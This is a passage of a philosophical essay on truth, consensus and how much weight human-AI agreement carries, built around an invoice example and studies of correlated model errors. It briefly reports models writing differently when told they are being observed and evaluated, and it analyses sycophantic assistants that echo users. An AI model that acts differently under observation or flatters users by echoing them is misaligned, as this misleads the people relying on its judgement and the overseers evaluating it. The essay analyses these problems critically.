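Habermas seems to have had doubts about the 1973 essay fairly soon. He never allowed it to appear in English, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. He set out his new position in a 1996 article on Rorty and then in a 1999 book, translated in 2003 as *Truth and Justification*.

Habermas changed his mind because of what was essentially Wellmer's dilemma. If people can come close to meeting the conditions for a rational agreement, their agreement may still be wrong. If the conditions are demanding enough to rule out error, nobody can come close to meeting them, and they cannot guide anyone. Habermas concluded that truth is not an *epistemic* concept, meaning that we cannot define it by what people could justify, even under ideal conditions.

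In the new view, the world makes a statement true, whatever an ideal discussion would conclude. Habermas still thought that people can settle a disputed claim only by giving reasons. In *Truth and Justification*, Habermas (2003) therefore asks how the world can be independent of our descriptions if we encounter it only through language.

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Habermas' Pragmatic Realism* (Italia, 2016) describes Habermas's answer, in which truth has one role in action and another in argument. When people act, they treat the beliefs they rely on as simply true. Habermas remarks that we would not step on a bridge or undergo an operation if we thought the knowledge behind it was unsafe. When something goes wrong, people stop relying on the belief and treat it as a claim that needs reasons. Once they reach a new agreement, they go back to acting on it without reservation. The firm would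 go through this cycle if it sent the demand as a matter of course, got an angry letter, argued about the payment, and then withdrew the fee.

Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, explains why Habermas still did not return to the correspondence theory. Habermas thought the theory assumes a world already divided into facts that match our sentences. In Habermas's view, the world contains only objects and events, and people form the facts about them in language. However, he no longer disagreed with a correspondence theorist about the invoice.

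Habermas kept the older view for moral norms. A norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. He thought there was no moral world, comparable to the world of objects, that norms had to match, so there is no further moral fact that people who reach such an agreement could be wrong about.

### What the revised theory leaves open

Italia argues that Habermas cannot explain the difference he now relies on between the objective and the social world. It may be true in some country that only a prince can become king, but people can change that by changing the rules. No amount of persuasion will turn water from H₂O into H₃O. Habermas had long explained the difference by the attitude speakers take, but the attitude people take to water doesn't affect its composition. Italia concludes that a realist must hold that things themselves differ in how independent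 they are, which Habermas's distrust of metaphysics made hard for him to accept.

Habermas also said that rightness is analogous to truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never explained the basis for the analogy. The revision also doesn't settle the dispute about competence, because agreement still has to justify us in calling a statement true, and we still need to know whose agreement does so.

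The revised theory also does little to explain how discussion and investigation fit together. Habermas tended to separate action from discourse, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, scientists test a claim by arguing about it and running experiments at the same time. The bookkeeper would have to do something similar. Discussion might give reason to suspect that there is a second account, but somebody would still have to check the records.

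Ueda's reading of the revised theory might help. On this reading, Habermas relies on a *reliabilist* idea of knowledge, in which knowledge depends on whether a belief comes from a reliable source rather than on whether it can be justified in argument. Searching one account's export is not a reliable way to find payments at a firm with two accounts, however well the bookkeeper and the assistant defend the result.

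### Testing a chat against the conditions

The bookkeeper has more control over an ordinary chat than the assistant does, although it looks like a discussion between equals because the two take turns and each can write as much as they like. The bookkeeper chooses the subject and can end the conversation at any point, while the assistant only replies. If the assistant's supplier has given it instructions that the bookkeeper cannot see, the supplier also influences the discussion without taking part in it.

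The bookkeeper and the assistant have closer to equal chances to challenge claims. The assistant can ask why the bookkeeper trusts the export, the bookkeeper can ask the assistant for its reasons, and either can question what "overdue" means. But a bookkeeper in a hurry may accept a fluent explanation without checking it.

Freedom from pressure is harder to judge. Habermas's rules exclude internal as well as external coercion. The bookkeeper cannot frighten the assistant in any obvious sense, but sycophancy looks rather like internal coercion, because an assistant whose training has made it inclined to agree does not object even when it is allowed to. The bookkeeper may also be under pressure, such as from a manager who wants the fees collected by Friday.

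Argument cannot establish sincerity, so the bookkeeper has to look at what the assistant does. For example, the bookkeeper can open a new chat, say that the payment has probably arrived, and ask the same question about the same file. If the assistant then agrees that the payment has probably arrived, its first answer was not evidence of a settled view.

The chat fails the fourth condition. The bookkeeper gives the instructions, and although the assistant may refuse some of them, it cannot normally hold the bookkeeper accountable. Nor does the assistant bear the consequences of its advice as a colleague would, since the bookkeeper will have to reply when the customer complains.

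These failures matter, but they did not cause the mistake about the payment. Two human colleagues of equal rank, both honest and under no pressure, would have reached the same conclusion from the same export. Only one of Habermas's later assumptions clearly bears on the error, which is that nobody who could make a relevant contribution has been left out. Here, nobody asked the customer, who could have made one.

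### Whether an assistant can take part in discourse

All this supposes that an assistant can make claims in the first place. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models cannot. He builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity, but his picture of cooperative speakers is close to Habermas's communicative action. His argument runs roughly as follows:

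1. Cooperative speakers have *discursive respect*. They are disposed to give proper weight to what their partner wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.
4. So these models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari supports the second step by asking what we owe a model. He says that people who receive this kind of respect in a joint activity ought to return it. You owe a colleague an apology or an explanation if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. He infers that the chatbot gave you no such respect to return. He suggests this is because present-day models cannot suffer the harm that a slight does to a person.

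Other philosophers think that chatbots do make assertions. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask us to imagine an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer produces it, so if the employee's announcement is an assertion, the computer's should be one too. Almotahari replies that a model may pass on knowledge as a reliable signal, like a monkey's call, without assuring anyone that its output is true.

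Almotahari's argument is stronger as an account of what we owe a model than of what a model can do. If closing the tab does an assistant no harm, we might owe it nothing, even if it takes careful account of the bookkeeper's goals. Almotahari would say that this is not respect in his sense. He may be right, but the bookkeeper mainly needs an assistant that tries to get the answer right.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) apply Habermas's categories directly in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious. They varied what they told the models about who was observing, with 20 debates for each version, and measured the variety of the models' vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Between the first and last rounds, this ratio rose by 24.9% and 24.2% in the two versions where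 the models were told they were being observed and evaluated, by 22.2% when the observer was an automated auditing system, and by 17.7% when researchers were only a passive audience.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this behaviour functionally analogous to strategic action, but they do not attribute intentions or awareness to the models. The debates show that a description of the audience can change how a model writes. But strategic action in Habermas's sense means trying to get one's way by influencing others, and a more varied vocabulary is poor evidence of that. People also write more carefully for an examiner without trying to manipulate anyone. The measure also has a weakness, because the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer and the models wrote longer messages for the passive audience.

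Neither study settles whether an assistant can be a full party to discourse. It can give reasons when the bookkeeper challenges a claim, which is much of what Habermas asks of a speaker, but it is less clear that it can take responsibility for the claim afterwards. In the invoice example, this doubt affects the assistant's agreement more than its objections. If the assistant had asked whether the firm had a second account, the question would have been just as good whether or not the assistant could assert anything. But the bookkeeper has to know what the assistant's agreement is based on before treating it as a second opinion.

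## Whether a conversation can do without the idea of truth

Peirce and Habermas connected agreement with truth in different ways, but both thought that people who argue about a claim are trying to find out whether it is true. Rorty thought that people could drop this aim and carry on much as before. Huw Price, who shares much of Rorty's pragmatism and his distrust of correspondence, replied that people would hardly argue without the idea of truth.

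To compare the two views, suppose that the assistant and the bookkeeper disagree about the invoice. The assistant says it is paid, because it has read an email in which the customer reports paying on 20 March. The bookkeeper says it is unpaid, having searched the export and found no payment.

### Rorty's case for justification alone

Rorty (1998), in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, starts from the pragmatist principle that what makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy. He argues that when people have a specific doubt about one of their beliefs, they can only look for more reasons for and against it, which is also how they would find out whether it is justified. If the doubt is so general that nothing could resolve it, they should ignore it, as Peirce advised. A bookkeeper who wonders whether the payment is really missing can check more records, but has no separate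 way to check whether the belief is true.

Rorty holds that justification is always justification to some audience, whose standards a belief either meets or fails to meet. He thinks inquirers who want their beliefs to be true as well as justified are making a mistake, because he agrees with deflationists that truth is not a further property of beliefs. *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) illustrates the mistake with an archer who wants to hit the bull's-eye and also to please the goddess Diana. Since Diana does not exist, the archer is really only trying to hit the bull's-eye.

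Rorty did keep the word "true", and distinguished three uses of it. We use it to endorse what somebody has said, and to talk about sentences, as in Tarski's schema. The third use is cautionary, as when we call a belief "perfectly justified, but perhaps not true". Rorty took this as a reminder that a better audience might reject what satisfies us, though it sounds like a comparison between the belief and reality. We can always imagine an audience with more information or imagination. For the bookkeeper, the caution means that somebody who had seen the statements for both accounts might not accept the export as proof.

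*The Pragmatic Value of Pragmatic Values* (2004) asks whether one audience can be "better informed" than another unless some ideal such as truth guides inquiry. The customer seems better informed than the bookkeeper because the customer knows where the money went. Rorty could answer that the bookkeeper would accept the customer's evidence by the bookkeeper's own standards. But the bookkeeper might also accept a forged receipt by those standards, and would not be better informed as a result.

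*Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* also finds a practical difference between truth and justification when we assess other people's beliefs. Suppose Homer believes that Bart has been arrested. To find out whether this belief is justified, Marge asks about Homer, including what his reasons are and whether he has ignored any evidence. To find out whether it is true, she asks about Bart. She can call the belief true even if she thinks Homer got it from a hallucination, but she can't call it true while disagreeing with him.

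Rorty's claim was about deciding what *I* should believe now, so this example does not refute it directly. But a conversation always involves someone else's beliefs. The bookkeeper can ask whether the assistant had good reason to trust the email and whether the money arrived, and the two answers may differ.

### Price's imagined speakers

Price published his reply, "Truth as Convenient Friction", in 2003. He had first presented it at a 1999 workshop that Rorty attended, as Price (2026) recalls in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*. In the reply, he accepts Rorty's principle about practice and argues that the idea of truth makes a very large difference to what people do.

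His argument is a thought experiment about a community called the Mo'ans, named after the "merely opinionated assertions" they make. They follow two rules:

1. *Sincerity*: say only what you believe.
2. *Justification*: say only what you have good reason to believe, by your own lights.

If a Mo'an lies or speaks carelessly, the others can object. But suppose one Mo'an says the invoice is unpaid, because the export shows no payment, and another says it is paid, because of the email. Both are sincere and have reasons, so neither has broken a rule, and they don't try to settle the disagreement. We can talk like this by adding "in my opinion" to everything we say. Price calls the result a "mere roll call of individual opinion".

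He thinks that we also follow a third rule:

3. *Truth*: a speaker who says something false has made a mistake, however sincere and well justified they were.

The invoice cannot be both paid and unpaid, so at least one of the two speakers has broken this rule. The bookkeeper will think it was the assistant, and an assistant that follows the rule will think it was the bookkeeper. Each therefore has a reason to object and to ask what the other is relying on. When they compare the email with the export, they may notice that both documents could be accurate if the firm has another account.

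People sometimes waive the third rule. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better. We tend not to think that either is mistaken. For Price, these *no-fault disagreements* make the rule easier to see, because we notice that something we normally do is missing.

### A rule without a correspondence theory

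Although the third rule mentions falsity, Price thinks he can explain it without a theory of what truth and falsity are, by describing what people do when they follow it. They approve of speakers they agree with and criticise speakers they disagree with. The bookkeeper can do this by comparing what the assistant says with what the bookkeeper already believes, without comparing either with reality. Price therefore agrees with deflationists that truth is not a substantial relation to the world, but he thinks most of them have overlooked what the idea of truth does in conversation.

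The explanation would be circular if disagreeing with somebody just meant thinking that they had said something false. Price acknowledges this problem and looks for part of the answer in Davidson's triangle, where two creatures can react differently before they have the idea of error. Davidson left open how they acquire that idea, and Price suggests that they start to treat a difference as the other one's fault. Social creatures already had ways of rewarding and punishing each other, so they only had to apply them to such differences.

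Price now compares his approach to what the philosopher Bernard Williams called an "imaginary genealogy", a story that uses a simpler, fictional state of affairs, rather than actual history, to show what a concept is for. Williams declined to give such a story for truth, partly because Davidson had argued that truth is too basic to define. Price replies that asking what we use a concept for is different from defining it. This seems right, since we can say what money is for without being able to define it in simpler terms.

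### Rorty's replies

Rorty answered Price in letters published in 2010, after Rorty's death. He first replied that we treat a disagreement as somebody's fault when we have to act together. For example, we don't mind which ice cream other people like best until the manufacturers decide to make only one flavour. Price objected that people also argue about matters that affect no joint action, including much of philosophy, and that they can disagree about whether a matter affects joint action.

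Knowles thinks this reply is better than Price allows. Plenty of arguments end with somebody saying "Whatever" because the matter isn't worth the trouble. Rorty also wanted to change how people argue, so he would not much mind that they sometimes argue for no practical purpose.

The firm must either send the demand or not, so the invoice seems to fit Rorty's explanation. But the need for a joint decision does not explain why the pair should look for the payment. They could act together without finding out whether the customer had paid, by tossing a coin, leaving the decision to the bookkeeper, or charging half the late fee. Rorty could add that they will have to justify the fee to the customer. That is a good reason to check, but it would disappear if they expected the customer to pay without reading the letter.

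Rorty's second reply was that the Mo'ans are impossible. If they never tried to correct one another, an outsider would have no reason to interpret their noises as assertions. He added that people cannot justify a claim by their own standards until they know what it is to justify one by the standards of others. Price thinks this objection undermines Rorty's own position. If speakers without the third rule could not make assertions, then the rule makes an enormous difference to practice, which Rorty had denied.

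That seems a little hasty, because Rorty may have meant that the Mo'ans lack shared standards of justification. Michael Bacon and David Macarthur have defended him this way, arguing that justification is communal from the start. Macarthur adds that it is open to revision, so someone who meets their community's standards still comes under pressure to change their mind when better information or methods of inquiry turn up. On this view, the bookkeeper and the assistant would compare their evidence because each has to justify a claim to the other, and Price's third rule would add nothing.

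Knowles replies that this defence works only for Rorty's later views. In 2000 Rorty conceded to Bjørn Ramberg, who was drawing on Davidson, that people can get particular things such as snow right or wrong, though not "reality in itself". With that concession, Rorty can easily explain why the bookkeeper thinks the assistant is mistaken, but he then has something very like the rule that Price wanted him to accept. The earlier Rorty, who recognised only usefulness and the standards of particular audiences, has more trouble with Price's argument. Bacon and Macarthur also don't address the ice cream example. If having to justify ourselves to others is enough to make us object to contrary opinions, they need to explain why we let some pass, such as those about ice cream.

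### Whether speakers could believe Price's explanation

Knowles, building on work by Paul Showler, raises a separate objection to Price. If the bookkeeper learns that people argue only because they naturally tend to find fault with anyone who disagrees, the bookkeeper might reasonably wonder why they should keep arguing. Price thought that we could no more stop caring about truth than we could stop caring about food or sex. He added that if his explanation did do damage, that would be a reason to keep it quiet, not to think it false. But it is easy to imagine someone who is tired of irresolvable political disputes, learns where the urge to argue comes from, and gives up political argument altogether.

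Price could try to prevent this by saying what the tendency is good for. Knowles considers two answers. The first, from Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, is that argument mainly serves to persuade other people that we are right. This is unlikely to restore anyone's confidence because, as Cesare Cozzo has argued, we distinguish between convincing people with reasons and getting them to agree by other means, such as threats. The second is that arguing helps us find out about our surroundings. That would give people a good reason to keep arguing, but it suggests that some claims answer to the world in a way that others do not, which Price's general theory rules out.

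This is a difficulty for Price, who wants one account that covers ethics, art history and quantum mechanics. It matters much less for the invoice, because the bookkeeper can accept that claims about payments must match what is in the bank and leave open whether claims about art must match anything.

*Truth's dialectical role* (2024) agrees with Price that we cannot understand factual conversation without the role truth plays in it, but disagrees about what that role is. It argues that people use the idea of truth to acknowledge or refuse a speaker's authority, and that Price's main conclusion against deflationism does not follow. Roughly, when the bookkeeper calls the assistant's statement true, the bookkeeper accepts it as something to rely on and pass on to others. But the bookkeeper cannot accept the assistant's authority for "paid" while maintaining "unpaid", so they still have a disagreement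 to resolve.

### An error to find or a preference to meet

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant, "No, it's unpaid. There's nothing in the export." One kind of assistant would take the disagreement as a sign of an error and try to find it. It would point out that the email gives a payment date but the export has no line for the payment, so either the customer is wrong or the export is incomplete. It would then ask which accounts the export covers, and would be open to finding that it had made the mistake itself.

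Another kind of assistant would treat the difference as a preference to meet, so it would apologise and mark the invoice unpaid. It would reach agreement sooner, but it would not ask the bookkeeper the one question that would have uncovered the payment. Its original statement would also have committed it to very little, so the bookkeeper could hardly disagree with it, just as one can hardly disagree with one of Pask's ordinary machines.

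The assistant is sometimes right to give way. If it drafts a friendly letter and the bookkeeper wants a curt one, neither has made a mistake, and the assistant should write the curt one. But people can phrase a factual claim as a preference. "I'd rather treat this one as unpaid" sounds like a request about bookkeeping, but anyone who acts on it will demand payment from a customer who has already paid.

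Price's account also has a gap here. He explains the third rule through approval and criticism, but people can end a disagreement by criticising the other party until they give in. A bookkeeper who dislikes being contradicted could do this to a compliant assistant in a sentence or two. The error would remain, and there would no longer be a disagreement to reveal it. The rule helps them only if they treat their disagreement as evidence that somebody is wrong and then find out who.

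### What negotiation takes for granted

Even if the bookkeeper and the assistant negotiated every difference, they could still disagree about what they had agreed. Suppose they compromise on half the late fee. A week later, the bookkeeper says they settled on half, and the assistant says they settled on no fee. If neither can be mistaken about this, they have no settlement to keep. They could negotiate about what they had agreed, but they might then disagree about the outcome of that negotiation too.

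Even two parties who care only about agreement must accept that either of them could be wrong about some things, including what they have agreed. As Rorty could say, they would settle a dispute about that by giving reasons, such as a note of the conversation, but the note helps only if both of them think there is a right answer. They can call a statement wrong without using the word "true", for example by saying "That's not what we said".

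If Price is right, the bookkeeper and the assistant can reach agreement without a theory of truth, but only if they treat disagreement as a sign of error. In the original case, though, both thought the payment was missing, so the third rule gave neither a reason to object.

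## How much an agreement between a person and an AI proves

The bookkeeper probably felt surer that the payment was missing once the assistant agreed. Whether that was reasonable depends on how often the two agree on wrong answers. Anyone who treats agreement as a fallible test of truth can work out how often that happens from how accurate each party is and how often they make the same mistakes.

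### Two independent opinions

Suppose the bookkeeper and the assistant each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about payments. The bookkeeper is right with probability *p* and the assistant with probability *q*. Suppose too that their mistakes are independent, so the assistant is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the bookkeeper gets wrong. Then both are right with probability *pq*, and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so they agree in both of these cases and in no others. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

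*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.9, they are both right on 630 questions in 1,000 and both wrong on 30. They agree 66% of the time, and 95.5% of their agreed answers are right, which is better than either does alone.

Odds make the assistant's contribution easier to see. The odds that the bookkeeper's answer is right are 7 to 3. The assistant's agreement multiplies them by *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 9 here, raising them to 21 to 1. Agreement from an assistant that guessed at random would leave them at 7 to 3.

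Agreement proves more when there are more ways to be wrong. If each question had four options, and each party, when wrong, picked one of the three wrong options at random, the two would give the same wrong answer on only 10 questions in 1,000. About 98.4% of their agreed answers would be right.

### An assistant that echoes the person

Sycophancy breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the assistant sees the bookkeeper's answer first, repeats it with probability *s*, and otherwise answers independently as before. An echo always produces agreement, and it is right whenever the bookkeeper is. The two therefore agree with probability

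*s* + (1 − *s*)(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)),

and they agree on the right answer with probability *sp* + (1 − *s*)*pq*. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that an agreed answer is right:

*p*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

With the same accuracies as before, the results are:

| Echo rate *s* | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are right | Agreed but wrong, per 1,000 questions |
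|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 95.5% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 80% | 165 |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 300 |

Echoing therefore makes agreement more common but weaker as evidence. When the assistant always echoes, agreed answers are right 70% of the time, which is the bookkeeper's own accuracy. Once *s* passes about 0.15, an agreed answer is less likely to be right than the answer the assistant would have given on its own, so the bookkeeper would do better to ask without revealing a view.

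In this model, the assistant disagrees only when it is not echoing, so it is right in 79% of disagreements whatever the echo rate. But echoing makes disagreements less frequent: there are 340 per 1,000 questions with no echoing, 170 at *s* = 0.5, and none at *s* = 1. A user who likes an assistant because it rarely contradicts them may be missing its most useful answers.

The bookkeeper also can't detect the echoing from the rate of agreement. Two independent parties who are each right about 91% of the time also agree on 83% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 99% of the time. To tell the two pairs apart, someone has to check a sample of the answers against the bank's records, or ask the assistant the same questions while claiming to hold the opposite view.

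### Condorcet's jury and the shared export

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, did a similar calculation for larger groups in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents his theorem for voters choosing between two answers. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of eleven.

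The theorem supports agreement only as a criterion of truth. It assumes that one of the answers is correct regardless of how anybody votes, so it would make no sense if a majority vote made an answer correct.

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. Voters who never meet can still make the same mistake if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same bad method. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels, where everyone's vote depends on the same evidence.

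The bookkeeper and the assistant share a body of evidence too. Suppose the export is complete for 95% of the invoices they check, and everyone reads it perfectly. One reader is right 95% of the time, and so is a majority of a thousand readers. If readers sometimes overlook a line, a larger group will catch more of these slips, but it still cannot be right more than 95% of the time.

Considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same doesn't rescue Condorcet's conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if it makes the votes independent. In some of those cases the evidence is misleading, so each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the customer paid an invoice into the second account, for example, each extra reader of the export makes a wrong majority more likely. Larger groups may still do better overall if misleading cases are the exception,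 but they don't become infallible.

### Aumann's theorem

Unlike Condorcet, whose voters do not discuss anything, the game theorist Robert Aumann considered people who tell each other what they think. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same *priors* (the probabilities they would assign before learning anything), and their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have learned quite different things. Something is common knowledge if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

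Aumann called the result mathematically trivial, and the proof is short. The first person's probability for the event must be the same in every situation consistent with the common knowledge, whatever that person has learned privately. Otherwise, that probability would not itself be common knowledge. If it is 60% in each situation, the average over all of them is also 60%, so that is the probability of the event given the common knowledge alone. The same reasoning applies to the second person, and since both started from the same priors, they must arrive at the same figure.

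In Aumann's illustration, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted and consider every weighting equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. They agree because each uses the other's estimate as evidence of a toss they did not see, not because they haggle.

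This model is hard for a person and an AI to satisfy. They would need the same priors, and each would have to trust the other to report its real opinion and reason correctly. If the assistant echoes the bookkeeper, its opinion no longer depends on what it has read, so the bookkeeper can infer nothing from it.

### Two coins and an agreement that comes too soon

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how such reasoners reach agreement. If each might have learned only finitely many things, they can take turns stating and revising their probabilities, and they will eventually agree. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing what they had learned.

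A person and an AI can agree on a probability without sharing what they know. In a simple example, a bookkeeper sees one fair coin, an AI assistant sees another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. The bookkeeper sees heads and knows that the other coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so the bookkeeper says 50%. The assistant reasons the same way and also says 50%. They agree at once, but each would have said 50% whatever their coin showed, so neither learns anything from the other's answer, however often they repeat it. If the bookkeeper instead said "mine is heads", the assistant would know for certain whether the coins match.

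Information about payments can combine in the same way. Suppose the assistant has read that a customer paid into an account ending in 42, and the bookkeeper knows that the export covers only the account ending in 17. Neither fact alone explains why the payment is missing from the export, but together they do.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis add that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, since almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. If each coin landed heads 51% of the time, a party who saw heads would say 51% and a party who saw tails would say 49%, so each could infer the other's coin from the other's opinion. This helps little in practice, because both parties must report their probabilities exactly and draw every inference from them. A bookkeeper who hears "about even" from an assistant could not tell 49% from 51%.

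Even perfect reasoners may agree for a while and then change their minds. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which two such reasoners each give a probability of 25% twice and then both move to 75%. Someone who read only the first four statements would think the matter settled, but each repetition rules out some things the speaker might have seen, until one of the reasoners can work out the rest.

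### When agreement captures the evidence

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) found a condition that rules out cases like the two coins. Two pieces of information are *substitutes* if each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The coins are the opposite, since each is useless alone but together they settle the question. When the parties' information is substitutable at every stage of the exchange, parties who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know.

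But "accuracy" here means closeness to that pooled estimate, which can be wrong. Two copies of the same information are perfect substitutes because the second adds nothing, so the bookkeeper and the assistant, who read the same export, easily meet the condition. They agreed on what their combined evidence supported, but they were wrong because the payment was in the other account.

An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* has an example that shows the difference between shared and independent evidence. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When the second hears that the first is 90% sure, the second becomes 94% sure. Once they say which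 flips they saw, that figure rises to 99% if they saw different flips, or falls back to 90% if they saw the same one, because the first person's opinion then adds no new evidence.

The invoice agreement was of the second kind. If the assistant had searched a statement from the other account, its second opinion would have been far more useful, and in this case the assistant would have disagreed.

More recent work tries to avoid assuming common priors and perfect reasoning. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a person and a model take turns predicting something each day. The main requirement is a form of calibration. Across the days when one party hears a certain prediction and responds with a certain prediction of its own, the average outcome must match its response. If both parties meet this requirement over enough days, they quickly come close to agreement on most of those days, and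 the predictions they agree on are more accurate than the ones they started with.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to information that the parties can't easily share, such as a doctor's impression of a patient's mood and a model's training on a vast number of records. It proves that the final predictions can match the best ones from a chosen class of methods that use both parties' information. The proof requires that whenever such a method could beat a constant guess, at least one party could beat that guess alone, if only slightly. The two coins don't meet this condition. The guarantees also require the parties to learn the outcomes regularly, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the predictions are calibrated. A bookkeeper who never learns which invoices were really unpaid has no such basis for trusting an agreement.

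### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A cautious bookkeeper might ask a second assistant the same question. If the two models erred independently, their agreement would be close to conclusive, but studies from 2025 and 2026 find that different models are often wrong on the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different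 designs.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair, because a user may not know in advance which model is best.

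Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, which matters more for the yes-or-no formula. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. They converted the correlation between errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*, this number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

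Ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two styles of prompt, had a correlation of about 0.21, so even when all ten agreed, they supplied only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, counting every vote as independent made one system look significantly better when a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

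Stronger judges were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, about one in 130 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, about one in 20 will be wrong. Agreement is then much weaker evidence than if their errors were independent, but it is still more reliable than a single model's answer, which is wrong about one time in 12.

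Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation hardly changed on their main dataset when they adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the smaller models' results. It also hardly changed for their main ten judges when they deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the answer key. This suggests that the correlation doesn't only reflect questions that are hard for everybody or mistakes in the key, but they did not identify its cause.

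Adding more models soon helps very little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in the models' rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. By the same formula, 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority barely reduced its errors. For different models, they describe each judgement as partly the model's own and partly common to all. Voting averages out the first part but leaves the second. If every model is right with probability *p*, and their underlying judgements have a correlation of *r*, an unlimited number of them would still be wrong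 with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*r*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 (close to the average that Li and Hai found between openly available models from different families), this comes to about 14%. A single model would be wrong 20% of the time.

Consensus can still work when errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote across independently trained models can choose correct answers better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning, and identifies low correlation between errors as the decisive condition. But independence does not make up for weaker judgment. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, which doubled the independent evidence, yet the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on the main dataset, slightly less than the 93.3%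 for the three strong judges from different companies.

Occasionally an agreement exposes an error in the record it contradicts. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions on which all 37 models were marked wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same answer, and on six others 36 of them did. In some cases of this kind, the test was flawed. The agreement was good evidence that something was wrong, but somebody had to look at the questions to find out whether the error was in the models' answers or in the test.

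These figures describe agreement between models. A person's errors may overlap with an assistant's more or less than the models' errors overlap with each other, depending on what the person knows and how much of it the assistant has learned from similar writing.

### When readers agree about an AI's reasoning

People can also agree with each other on a mistaken account of what an AI is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers often take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

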